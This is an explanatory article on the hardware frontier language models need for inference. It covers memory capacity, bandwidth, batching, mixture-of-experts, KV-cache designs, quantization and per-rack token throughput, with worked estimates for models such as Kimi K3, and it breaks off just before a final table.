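# The Hardware Needed to Run Frontier Language Models, and How It Scales with Model Size

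## What happens when a language model runs?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It consists mostly of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, and its size usually means how many of these it has. Engineers call running a trained model "inference". The largest models need many specialised chips for inference. The number matters to companies that sell access to models, evaluators who test them for dangerous abilities, and governments that might want to check whether others are keeping to an agreement on AI. Their estimates all start from what a chip does while a model reads a prompt and writes an answer.

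### From prompt to answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or part of one, and converts each token into a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model. These lists pass through a stack of layers (40 in Llama 2-13B, an older model from Meta). Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes a "query" for the current token, compares it with a "key" for every earlier token, and mixes in the earlier tokens' "values" according to how well the query and key match. This is how the model can link a pronoun to a name earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. It holds about two thirds of the parameters in an ordinary model, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software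 picks one.

That produces a single token. To get the next, the software adds the new token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. If each run started from scratch, the chip would process 1,000 tokens, then 1,001, then 1,002, for a total of roughly 625,000 in this example. But the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so practical systems keep them in memory, in a store called the KV cache. With the cache, the chip processes only 1,499 tokens in the whole exchange. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers then at Google DeepMind, explains that feed-forward work grows with the square of the text's length without a cache, but only in proportion to the length with one.

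The cache divides the work into two stages. During prefill the model processes the entire prompt together, fills the cache and produces the first token of the answer. During decode it takes one token at a time, reads the cache, appends that token's keys and values and produces the next token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as inherently parallel and decode as inherently sequential, since no chip can start on the tenth word of an answer before the ninth exists. (They note one exception, diffusion models, which draft all the tokens at once and then refine them.)

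### Two operations per parameter

Nearly all the arithmetic in a layer consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a grid of weights. To produce each output, the chip multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the product to a running total. A grid with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, and using it takes six multiplications and six additions. Each weight therefore requires two operations per token, and a model in which every token uses all N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, still derives it the same way. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion FLOP for each token, whether it is reading the token or writing it.

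The 2 is partly a convention. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, and some measuring tools count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two because chip makers do so when they advertise speeds. Anyone who mixes the conventions will be off by a factor of two.

The rule also leaves out the work of comparing queries with keys, which uses no weights and grows with the length of the text. Sources disagree on how long a text must be before this matters. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip company MatX, said in a 2026 lecture on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Reiner Pope*, that the effect becomes noticeable only at millions of tokens. But *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the textbook Pope co-wrote, How To Scale Your Model, calculates that the omitted work equals the work on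 the weights at about 64,000 tokens, for a model that represents each token with some 8,000 numbers. The textbook shows its derivation, and the extra term in Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a similar length, so 2N is best treated as a rule for short and medium texts and an undercount for very long ones.

### Why one user leaves a chip idle

A chip can run short of three things. Memory capacity is how much it can hold, memory bandwidth is how fast data moves from memory to the units that do arithmetic, and arithmetic speed is how many FLOP those units complete per second. The H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that engineers still use as a reference point, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA. Its arithmetic speed on 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion FLOP per second. (Nvidia's own table gives double that, a figure for calculations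 in which half the weights are zeros in a regular pattern.)

Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. At 16 bits, or two bytes, 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB, compared with 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Lower precision also means fewer bytes to move, and many chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, but the model can become less accurate. Patel and Singh report that current methods can shrink weights to 3 or 4 bits with very little loss of accuracy, but that the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs are harder to shrink, because in models above roughly 7 billion parameters a few of them are about a hundred times larger than the rest.

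When the 7-billion-parameter model runs at 16 bits on one H100, prefill for the 1,000-token prompt takes 14 trillion FLOP, or about 14 milliseconds of arithmetic. The timings here come from dividing by the chip's rated speeds, not from published measurements, and real systems run slower. The chip also has to read the 14 GB of weights once, which takes about 4 milliseconds, but it can do this while it calculates, so the arithmetic determines how long prefill takes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the same shortcut for far larger models, taking the time for a stage to be either the calculation time or the data-movement time, whichever is longer.

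During decode, the chip must read all 14 GB again for each token it writes. Moving that data takes about 4 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes only 14 millionths of a second, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The full 500-token answer takes a little over two seconds, around 150 times as long as reading a prompt twice its length.

Prices are consistent with the arithmetic. Pope recalls that model providers have tended to charge three to five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and takes the gap as a sign that bandwidth limits decode. This evidence is indirect, because companies also consider competitors and margins when they set prices.

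The remedy is to generate text for many requests together, in a batch. After a weight reaches the arithmetic units, the chip can use it for every request in the batch, so the machine reads the weights only once per step. *FlashAccel* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of memory system, notes that all requests share the weights but each has its own KV cache. The table continues the same example, with 1,000 tokens of context per request and a cache the size of Llama 2 7B's, about half a gigabyte for that length.

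| Requests in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Share of time the arithmetic units are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 GB | 4.3 ms | 230 | 230 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 31 GB | 9.2 ms | 109 | 3,500 | 5% |
| 125 | 80 GB | 24 ms | 42 | 5,300 | 7% |

Serving 32 requests at once instead of one multiplies the total output by 15 and roughly halves the speed each person sees. Increasing the number to 125 adds much less, because by then the caches make up more than four fifths of the data and the chip's memory is full.

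Without the caches, increasing the batch size would keep raising throughput for longer. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per request, or one operation per byte. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, according to Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks*, so it would take about 295 requests to keep the arithmetic units fully busy with the weights. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates 240 for one of Google's chips and supports this with a timing test on a small model, in which the time per step hardly rose until the batch reached about 240, then rose linearly.

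In practice, memory often runs out first. *PipeMax* (2026), a paper on running models in bulk on cheaper servers, puts the cache for 512 requests of 1,024 tokens at about 133 GB for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. That is more than twice the size of the model's 16-bit weights. Designers have responded by shrinking the cache. Mistral 7B is about the same size as Llama 2 7B, but Patel and Singh put its cache at 0.54 GB for about 4,000 tokens, compared with Llama's 2.1 GB, because groups of its queries share the same keys and values. A smaller cache can also make output much faster. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that Llama 2-13B on eight Google chips would produce 964 tokens per second with a batch of 240, although that batch would need more than ten times the available memory. With a cache one fifth the size, the same batch would produce 4,529 tokens per second.

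Batching need not cause long waits. Pope compares it to a train timetable. A new step starts about every 20 milliseconds with whichever requests are ready, and a request that just misses one gets its first result within 40 milliseconds. The interval is roughly the time a chip needs to read its entire memory once. A longer interval would mean reading the same data twice for no benefit. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* puts the H100's read time at 24 milliseconds, which matches the last row of the table.

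Arithmetic usually limits prefill and bandwidth usually limits decode, but batch size and text length can change this. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for the two stages, finds that prefill becomes sensitive to bandwidth when prompts are very short (64 tokens, for example) or very long, and that decode moves towards the arithmetic limit in large batches. In *Inference Performance from First Principles*, Eric Schreiber of the German company Aleph Alpha writes that when texts are long, reading the cache takes longer than reading the weights if there are few users, and memory capacity is the hard limit if there are many.

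### Total and active parameters

Everything so far assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Most large models are now mixture-of-experts models. In these, each layer's feed-forward part consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. These models therefore have both a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters, the ones used to process a single token. Mixtral 8×7B, an early example, has 46.7 billion total parameters and 12.9 billion active parameters.

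The 2-FLOP rule applies to the active parameter count, so Mixtral needs about 26 billion FLOP per token, where a dense model of its full size would need 93 billion. Its memory requirement does not fall in the same way, because the next token may use any expert and all of them have to stay loaded. The full model takes 93.4 GB at 16 bits in Patel and Singh's table. Ma and Patterson therefore see the design as helpful for training but a burden for inference, since it lets a model grow much larger for a modest rise in training cost, but the larger model needs more memory to run. The largest of these models do not fit on one chip, so the chips holding them must also pass data to one another at every layer, and that traffic can become the slowest part.

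The memory bandwidth a mixture-of-experts model needs depends on the batch size. For a single request, the chip has to read only the chosen experts. In a large batch, different tokens choose different experts, so the chip has to read nearly all of them. Each expert then serves only a fraction of the batch, so the batch has to be much larger to keep the arithmetic units busy. Pope's rule for the required batch size is about 300 requests multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, Pope uses a ratio of 8 and gets roughly 2,400. But the parameter counts given in the same lecture, 37 billion active out of about 700 billion, make the ratio 19 and the batch about 5,700. By either estimate, a mixture-of-experts model runs efficiently only for an operator with thousands of requests to process at the same time.

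### One copy, many users or a fixed job

"How much hardware does this model need?" can mean three things, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different questions. The first meaning is the least hardware that will hold one working copy of the model. Memory capacity determines this minimum, as Ma and Patterson note, and one H100 has plenty for the 7-billion-parameter model.

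It can also mean the hardware needed to serve the public, which depends on how many people use the model at once and how fast each expects an answer. By the table's figures, serving a thousand simultaneous users with the same model would take 8 chips to give each user 42 tokens per second, or 32 chips to give each user 109.

It can also mean the hardware needed to finish a set amount of work, such as a safety evaluation that requires a billion tokens of output. Nobody is reading the output as it appears, so the operator can fill every batch to the limit. How To Scale Your Model names evaluations as a case where total output is the main goal. One chip working on one request at a time would take 50 days to generate the billion tokens. With 125 requests in each batch, it would take a little over two days. The number of chips needed then depends mostly on the deadline.

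## How much memory does it take to hold a frontier-size model?

To run a model at full speed, a machine needs room for three things in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside each AI chip. These are the weights, the KV cache, and some working space for intermediate results. The weights take the same amount of room whether the machine has one user or a thousand:

weight memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

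The memory needed for a mixture-of-experts model also depends on all its parameters, not just the active ones. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB, or 2 terabytes (TB), at 16 bits each, and 500 GB at 4 bits each.

A standard H100 server has eight chips and 640 GB of memory. Nvidia's newer systems link 72 chips in one rack so they can work as a single machine. Epoch AI puts a rack of GB200 chips at 13.4 TB and a rack of the later GB300 chips at 20.7 TB. The newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia says is in full production, also has 20.7 TB, but it reads its memory about 2.4 times as fast as the GB300 rack, at 1,400 TB per second.

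Google rents out its own chips, called TPUs. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the seventh generation, Ironwood, as generally available and all four eighth-generation designs as "coming soon". An Ironwood chip has about 206 GB of HBM (listed as 192 GiB in Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*). ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* reports 64 chips per rack, which makes 13.2 TB. The rack is less of a boundary for Google, which links up to 9,216 of these chips in one "pod" with about 1,900 TB. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 288 GB per chip for the upcoming TPU 8i, as much as a Vera Rubin chip has.

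The table applies the formula to three round model sizes, counting only the weights. Its figures are calculations from the capacities above, not measurements. The rack columns give the share of one rack that the weights would fill.

| Total parameters | Precision | Weights | H100 servers needed | GB200 rack | GB300 or Vera Rubin rack | Ironwood rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 16 bits | 200 GB | 1 | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
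| 100 billion | 8 bits | 100 GB | 1 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 100 billion | 4 bits | 50 GB | 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1 trillion | 16 bits | 2 TB | 4 | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| 1 trillion | 8 bits | 1 TB | 2 | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| 1 trillion | 4 bits | 500 GB | 1 | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 10 trillion | 16 bits | 20 TB | 32 | 149% | 97% | 152% |
| 10 trillion | 8 bits | 10 TB | 16 | 75% | 48% | 76% |
| 10 trillion | 4 bits | 5 TB | 8 | 37% | 24% | 38% |

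The leading American companies do not disclose the size of their best models, so the bottom rows are hypothetical, though NVIDIA uses a 10-trillion-parameter model in its projections for the Vera Rubin rack. At 8 bits or fewer, a model of that size fits in any of these racks. At 16 bits, it nearly fills a GB300 rack, leaving 0.7 TB for everything else.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters stored mostly at 4 bits, which should take 1.4 TB, but the download is 1.56 TB. The cloud company Hyperstack explains that part of the difference comes from the 4-bit format, which adds a shared scaling number to each block of weights. The rest comes from parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision, including the attention weights and the experts that process every token, according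 to SemiAnalysis' specifications page *Kimi K3*. The file averages about 4.5 bits per parameter, 11% more than the nominal 4 bits.

### What low precision costs

Rounding weights to 3 or 4 bits reduces accuracy only slightly, according to Patel and Singh, and some developers now build the rounding into training. Moonshot AI's announcement *Kimi K3* (2026) describes training the model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate numbers starting with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a developer trains a model on worked examples of good answers. Training can then compensate for the rounding errors, which remain if a developer rounds a finished model. SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* also lists 4-bit weights as native to Moonshot's earlier K2.5 family and to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The original versions of such models are 4-bit, so the 16-bit rows of the table greatly overstate the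 memory they need.

Kimi K3's results suggest that a 4-bit model can perform close to the frontier. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although Moonshot concedes that K3 trails that model overall. The announcement does not compare K3 with a 16-bit version of itself, so these scores do not show how much rounding reduced its quality. Gupta and Mugazambi also write that 4-bit arithmetic on Google's TPU 8t maintains accuracy for large models, but they give no test results.

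There is less reason to expect a model to stay as capable below 3 bits per weight. *Kimi K3*, a listing by the chip-rental company Vast.ai, offers 1-bit and 2-bit versions that run on a single server. By the formula, these would take about 350 GB and 700 GB. A 1-bit weight can have only two values and a 2-bit weight only four, so these versions may be less capable than the model its developer tested.

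### How attention design shrinks the KV cache

For each token of each open request, the KV cache takes up:

cache bytes per token = layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number

Each layer compares queries with keys in many parallel units called heads. In the original design, every head stores its own key and value for each token. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. Each token therefore takes 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 numbers per layer, or 524 kilobytes (kB) across all 32 layers at 16 bits per number. A text of 100,000 tokens would need 52 GB, nearly four times as much as the model's weights, though Llama 2 cannot read texts that long.

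Designers have found several ways to shrink the cache. Mistral 7B has a smaller cache because it uses grouped-query attention, in which its 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values. MiniMax M3 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Open, an 816-billion-parameter model from October 2026, also use this approach, according to SemiAnalysis.

Latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, compresses the keys and values further. The chip stores one short list of numbers per token, from which it can recover the keys and values of every head. In Kimi K3 that list has 576 numbers. With K3's 96 heads, the original design would store 24,576, or 43 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that latent attention roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic during decode, because the chip compares each query with a 512-number list instead of a 128-number key. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile because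 the arithmetic units would otherwise be mostly idle while waiting for data.

A third method removes the growing cache from some layers. These layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with each new token. The summary cannot preserve every detail of a long text, so designers combine linear attention layers with layers that keep a growing cache. K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and latent attention in the other 24. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, also alternates between linear and full attention, according to NVIDIA.

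The summaries also take up memory. In K3, each of the 96 heads in a linear layer stores a 128 × 128 grid of numbers. At 16 bits per number, the grids in all 69 linear layers take about 217 megabytes (MB) per request. Latent attention in those layers would take 79 kB per token, so the mixed design saves memory only when a request is longer than about 2,700 tokens, a small fraction of the million that K3 can take in.

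The next table compares five open models at 16 bits. The Qwen3-32B figure comes from the cache size reported in *PipeMax*. The K2.6 figure is double Epoch AI's estimate of 280 MB for 8,000 tokens at 8 bits, and the others are calculated with the formula.

| Model | Total parameters | Attention design | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | Original | 524 kB | 52 GB |
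| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | Grouped-query | 131 kB | 13 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | Grouped-query | 254 kB | 25 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Latent | 70 kB | 7 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Latent in 24 layers, linear in 69 | 28 kB | 2.8 GB, plus 0.2 GB fixed |

Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, yet its cache takes about a ninth as much memory per token. Storing the cache at 8 bits, as many of the recommended setups for K3 do, halves that. So even someone who correctly guesses the parameter count of a model whose design is secret will be very unsure how much memory its cache needs.

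Sparse attention, by contrast, mainly reduces how much of the cache the chip has to read. In the form used by Z.ai's GLM-5, the model selects a limited number of earlier tokens at each step and the chip reads only their entries, so it moves less data and does less arithmetic. The full cache still has to stay in memory because a later step may select any of the skipped tokens.

### Comparing the formula with real deployments

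Kimi K3 is a good test of these calculations because anyone can download it and several groups have published setups. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, calls for at least eight GB300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. Eight GB300s have 2.3 TB, enough for the 1.56 TB of weights and a large cache. Eight GB200s have only 1.49 TB, slightly less than the weights need, and the guide's GB200 setups use at least 16.

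A user on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reported measurements from running K3 on 16 H200 chips, an older type with 141 GB of memory each. The weights took up 102.75 GB on each chip, a little more than the 98 GB that an even split would give. The cache was allotted 7.95 GB per chip, enough for 308,608 tokens. That left about 30 GB, roughly a fifth of the chip's memory, for working space, reserves and other data.

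The formula reproduces the cache figure almost exactly. With 24 layers, 576 numbers per layer and two bytes per number, 308,608 tokens take 8.53 billion bytes, or 7.95 GB in the binary units such software reports. The match implies that each of the 16 chips stored a full copy of the cache. Many vLLM setups avoid this duplication by dividing the cached tokens among the chips. Without this division, 16 chips could hold the model but not the cache for even one request of the maximum length, about a million tokens.

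Software can waste memory in other ways. An early version of vLLM for K3, which the same user had tried first, loaded 130 GB of weights onto each chip. Doubling the number of chips to 32 reduced this only to 127 GB, apparently because every chip was loading its own copy of some large component. This left too little memory for a useful cache. The H200 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so the software must expand the weights to 16 bits before using them. Low precision still saves memory, but the gain in speed is smaller.

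Other models fit the pattern. Qwen3.8 needs about 2.4 TB at 8 bits, slightly more memory than eight GB300 chips have, and NVIDIA's published results for it come from a full GB300 rack. Yotta Labs (2026) says GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, needs roughly 744 GB at 8 bits, and recommends a server with eight H200s. That memory figure is exactly one byte per parameter, so it probably comes from the same formula and is not an independent check.

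The trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, which the first table fits into one H100 server, would leave little memory free. With the same overhead as Kimi K3, its file would be about 557 GB. vLLM's K3 setups reserve 10% to 12% of memory, or 64 to 77 GB on this server, which would leave only 6 to 19 GB for caches. One H100 server is therefore about the smallest system that could run such a model from fast memory, and it could handle only a few long requests at a time. vLLM's *Kimi K2.5*, a guide to a real model of this size, includes a setup with four GB200 chips, which have 744 GB in total.

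Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, eight times vLLM's minimum. It does so for efficiency, because the experts are spread over many chips that constantly exchange data, and K3 runs better when more of those chips have fast links to one another. vLLM's minimum is enough for someone who wants one working copy, but a company with many customers has reason to follow Moonshot's recommendation.

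### Running a model from slower memory

A model too big for the available HBM can still run if the operator keeps some of the weights in the server's ordinary memory, or on disk, and moves them to the chips as needed. Ordinary memory costs less per gigabyte, and there is more of it. A Vera Rubin rack has up to 54 TB, according to NVIDIA, on top of its 20.7 TB of HBM. Together they could hold the weights of a model with 37 trillion parameters at 16 bits.

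Ordinary memory is much slower than HBM. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives a bandwidth of 1.2 TB per second for the ordinary memory attached to each general-purpose processor in the rack. Each processor serves two AI chips, whose HBM delivers a combined 38.5 TB per second, 32 times as much.

How much slow memory limits speed depends on the number of users. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, or 16 GB at 4 bits. Reading that much from one processor's ordinary memory takes about 13 milliseconds, so a single user could get at most 75 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone reads. In a large batch, nearly every expert is used at every step, so the processor would have to read all 500 GB. That would take 0.4 seconds, and each user would get two or three tokens per second. Slow memory therefore suits someone who wants a private copy of a mixture-of-experts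 model much better than it suits a company serving the public.

Home computers are slower still. SpecPicks, a consumer hardware site, says that a computer with one high-end graphics card and most of a trillion-parameter model in ordinary memory produces 1 to 4 tokens per second at 2 or 3 bits per parameter. The site is not a strong source, but the range is plausible. SpecPicks puts the model's active parameters at about 100 billion, so the computer must read roughly 30 GB per token at that precision, and desktop memory delivers somewhere around 100 GB per second.

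Disks are the slowest choice. In the H200 deployment, loading Kimi K3 from shared storage took about 11 minutes at 2.3 GB per second. At that speed, fetching all 104 billion active parameters from storage for every token would take about 25 seconds per token, or three and a half hours for a 500-token answer. A good local drive would be several times faster, and keeping the most-used parts of the model in memory would help further, but the model would still be too slow for practical conversation.

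Some data suits slow memory because the chips seldom read it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a 196-billion-parameter memory component separate from its main network, and one of Alibaba's recent models has a lookup table of 51 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis. A model reads only a few entries of such a table for each token, so an operator should be able to keep it outside HBM with little loss of speed.

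Ordinary memory can also hold the caches of paused conversations. One of vLLM's setups for Kimi K3 sets aside about 2.4 TB for them on a single eight-chip server. When the user returns, the system copies the cache back to the chips instead of processing the whole text again. Moonshot says that more than 90% of the input tokens in coding work on its own service come from stored caches, and it charges a tenth of the normal price for those tokens.

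## How many tokens can one rack of chips produce?

A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up less than 4% of the memory in a GB200 rack. How fast the rack runs the model depends on its arithmetic speed, its bandwidth, and how fully the operator uses both. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI calculates the output of one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 (a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active), then corrects the result using benchmark runs.

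In the main case, every request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. Many benchmarks use these lengths, which are a little above the averages of about 6,000 and 800 that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, found in its own traffic. The rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit FLOP per second and read 576 TB per second from memory.

### The time each stage takes

The rack reads K2.6's 500 GB of weights in 0.87 milliseconds, and one read is enough for the whole batch's prefill. At two operations per active parameter for each token, prefilling one request's 8,000 tokens takes 512 trillion FLOP, or 0.71 milliseconds of the rack's time. The attention comparisons bring the total to about 1 millisecond per request. A batch of 100 requests therefore needs about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic but less than 1 millisecond of data movement.

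Decode reads the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds regardless of batch size. Reading the KV caches adds about half a millisecond per request over the whole answer. The table gives both times for a batch of B requests.

| Stage | Arithmetic | Data movement | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1 ms × B | 0.9 ms + 0.0005 ms × B | Arithmetic |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.3 or 0.5 ms × B | 868 ms + 0.5 ms × B | Bandwidth |

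The article puts decode arithmetic at 0.3 milliseconds where it derives the figure but at 0.5 milliseconds where it combines the stages. The calculations below use 0.5, as Epoch AI's final formula does. The data-movement figure for decode is slightly too high for batches below about 100 requests, because batches that small do not use every expert.

### Overlapping the two stages

If the rack finished prefill before starting decode, its memory would be mostly idle during prefill and its arithmetic units mostly idle during decode. Chunked prefill avoids much of this waste by cutting each new prompt into slices and processing one slice alongside each decode step. The arithmetic units can then work on new prompts while the memory supplies data for existing answers. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* notes that this also helps users, because their answers keep arriving while the rack processes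 someone else's long prompt.

With perfect overlap, the time to finish a batch is whichever is longer, the total arithmetic or the total data movement:

time = the larger of (1.5 ms × B) and (869 ms + 0.5 ms × B)

The two are equal at a batch of 869. At that size, the rack performs a step every 1.3 milliseconds, and in each step it writes 869 output tokens and reads about 7,000 input tokens. The whole batch takes 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds if the stages ran one after the other. The next table applies the formula to other batch sizes.

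| Requests in the batch | Time to finish | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.1 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3 s | 667,000 | 333 |
| 10,000 | 15 s | 667,000 | 67 |

Up to 869 requests, each added request raises total output because the time spent reading the weights is shared among more requests. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so extra requests slow down every request without increasing total output. If decode arithmetic took 0.3 milliseconds per request instead of 0.5, the turning point would be about 1,090 requests and the maximum about 770,000 tokens per second.

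In practice, the overlap is less complete than this. The feed-forward layers use the same weights for all tokens, so software can easily combine prompt slices with answers in progress. In attention, each request has its own cache, so the chip has to do that work separately for each one. Epoch AI says this matters little at 8,000 tokens but more for longer texts, and includes it in its final figures.

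### Getting several tokens from one step

Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the rack has to read the weights. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks them all in a single step, much as it processes a prompt, and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens and the main model accepts the first two. The main model then supplies the third token itself, so one read of its weights has produced three tokens. Many newer models use small built-in modules instead of a separate draft model.

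Checking several tokens takes more arithmetic than writing one, and some of that arithmetic is wasted on wrong guesses. The method therefore increases throughput only when bandwidth is the limit. Epoch AI estimates that the best current versions triple decode throughput at a given batch size but raise total throughput by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because prefill gets no faster.

In the idealised model, speculative decoding lets the rack approach its maximum of 667,000 tokens per second with fewer users, but it cannot raise that maximum, because the chips' arithmetic speed sets it. Epoch AI's full calculation, which includes both techniques and the more realistic treatment of attention, gives 610,000 tokens per second in one passage and 640,000 in another, so the uncalibrated estimate is approximate.

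### Correcting for real machines

Chips rarely reach their advertised speeds, and 72 chips also spend time exchanging data. Epoch AI estimated these losses by fitting three corrections to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture as K2.6. In the best fit, the chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and each step has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. Together, these corrections lower the estimate for the rack from 640,000 to about 400,000 output tokens per second. The arithmetic correction alone would lower it to 416,000. The two results should be close when the batch is large enough for arithmetic to be the limit.

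The 65% figure agrees with other evidence. Schreiber, who built a similar calculator and tested it on DeepSeek-V3, cites attention software that reaches about 66% of a chip's peak speed and matrix-multiplication software that reaches about 78%. The 30% figure for bandwidth looks low because it also has to account for communication between chips, which Epoch AI does not model separately.

The fixed delay matters most when there are few users. At 5 milliseconds per step, no user could receive more than 200 tokens per second without speculative decoding, however fast the memory is. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of Z.ai's GLM-5, which reads about 42 GB per token at 8 bits. Eight B200 chips, with a combined bandwidth of 64 TB per second, should therefore be able to give a single user about 1,500 tokens per second. The best 8-bit result with ordinary software was 114 tokens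 per second, on the slightly newer B300. TileRT, which runs the whole decode stage as one continuous program, reached 340 on eight B200s. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the gap to the time chips spend starting and synchronising thousands of small programs.

Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 is still an extrapolation. The uncorrected formula overestimated the benchmark results by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput, and even the largest benchmark run used far fewer chips than a full rack contains.

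### The effect of longer inputs

Epoch AI also models requests with 25,000 input tokens, typical of coding agents, and with 128,000, for long sessions. It reports these cases only as totals for the about 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. The averages below are those totals divided by the number of racks.

| Input tokens per request (output always 1,000) | Output tokens per second per rack | Input and output tokens per second per rack |
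|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 420,000 | 3.8 million |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 3.3 million |
| 128,000 | 10,000 | 1.3 million |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the first row to the last, mostly because the rack has to read 16 times as much text for an answer of the same length. The total number of tokens processed per second, including input, falls to about a third, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length. In the 8,000-token case, attention takes roughly 0.3 milliseconds of the 1 millisecond of prefill per request. An input 16 times as long needs 16 times as much work on the weights, which takes about 11 milliseconds, and 256 times as much on attention, which takes about 75. Long inputs also reduce the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit, from 869 to 130 at 25,000 tokens, according to Epoch AI.

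One published measurement is close to the last row. Wccftech reports that the LMSYS team ran a DeepSeek model on long texts at 226 tokens per second per GB300 chip, 1.53 times the GB200 result. That works out to about 16,000 tokens per second for a GB300 rack and 11,000 for a GB200 rack. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison is rough because the model is different and the text lengths may be too.

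For agents, 10,000 is probably too low. Epoch AI assumes that the rack must process the full text of every request from scratch. But a coding agent resends nearly the same text at each turn, with a little added at the end, so the system can reuse most of the KV cache. In SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark, which replays recorded coding sessions, the median input is 140,000 tokens. In the median case, up to 99.2% of the input could come from a stored cache, which leaves only about 1,100 tokens to process.

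By Epoch AI's numbers, a request whose entire 128,000-token input came from a cache would add about 4.5 GB of reading to every decode step. With the corrected bandwidth and the 5-millisecond delay, a GB200 rack could serve around 800 such requests at once at 35 tokens per second each, the slowest speed Epoch AI considers acceptable. The total would be roughly 28,000 tokens per second, nearly three times the figure in the table, even without speculative decoding. It would be lower whenever a cache had expired or had to be reloaded from slower memory.

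### What the benchmarks measure

InferenceX, the SemiAnalysis project that supplied Epoch AI's 111 runs, tests open models on real machines. Its headline figures are much higher than Epoch AI's because they count input tokens as well as output tokens. In one run on B200 chips, 64 requests each received 29.3 output tokens per second, or 1,875 in total, but the reported throughput was 4,021 tokens per second for each chip. The tests have eight input tokens for every output token, so dividing the reported throughput by nine gives the output alone. Multiplying that result by 72 chips gives the rack figures below.

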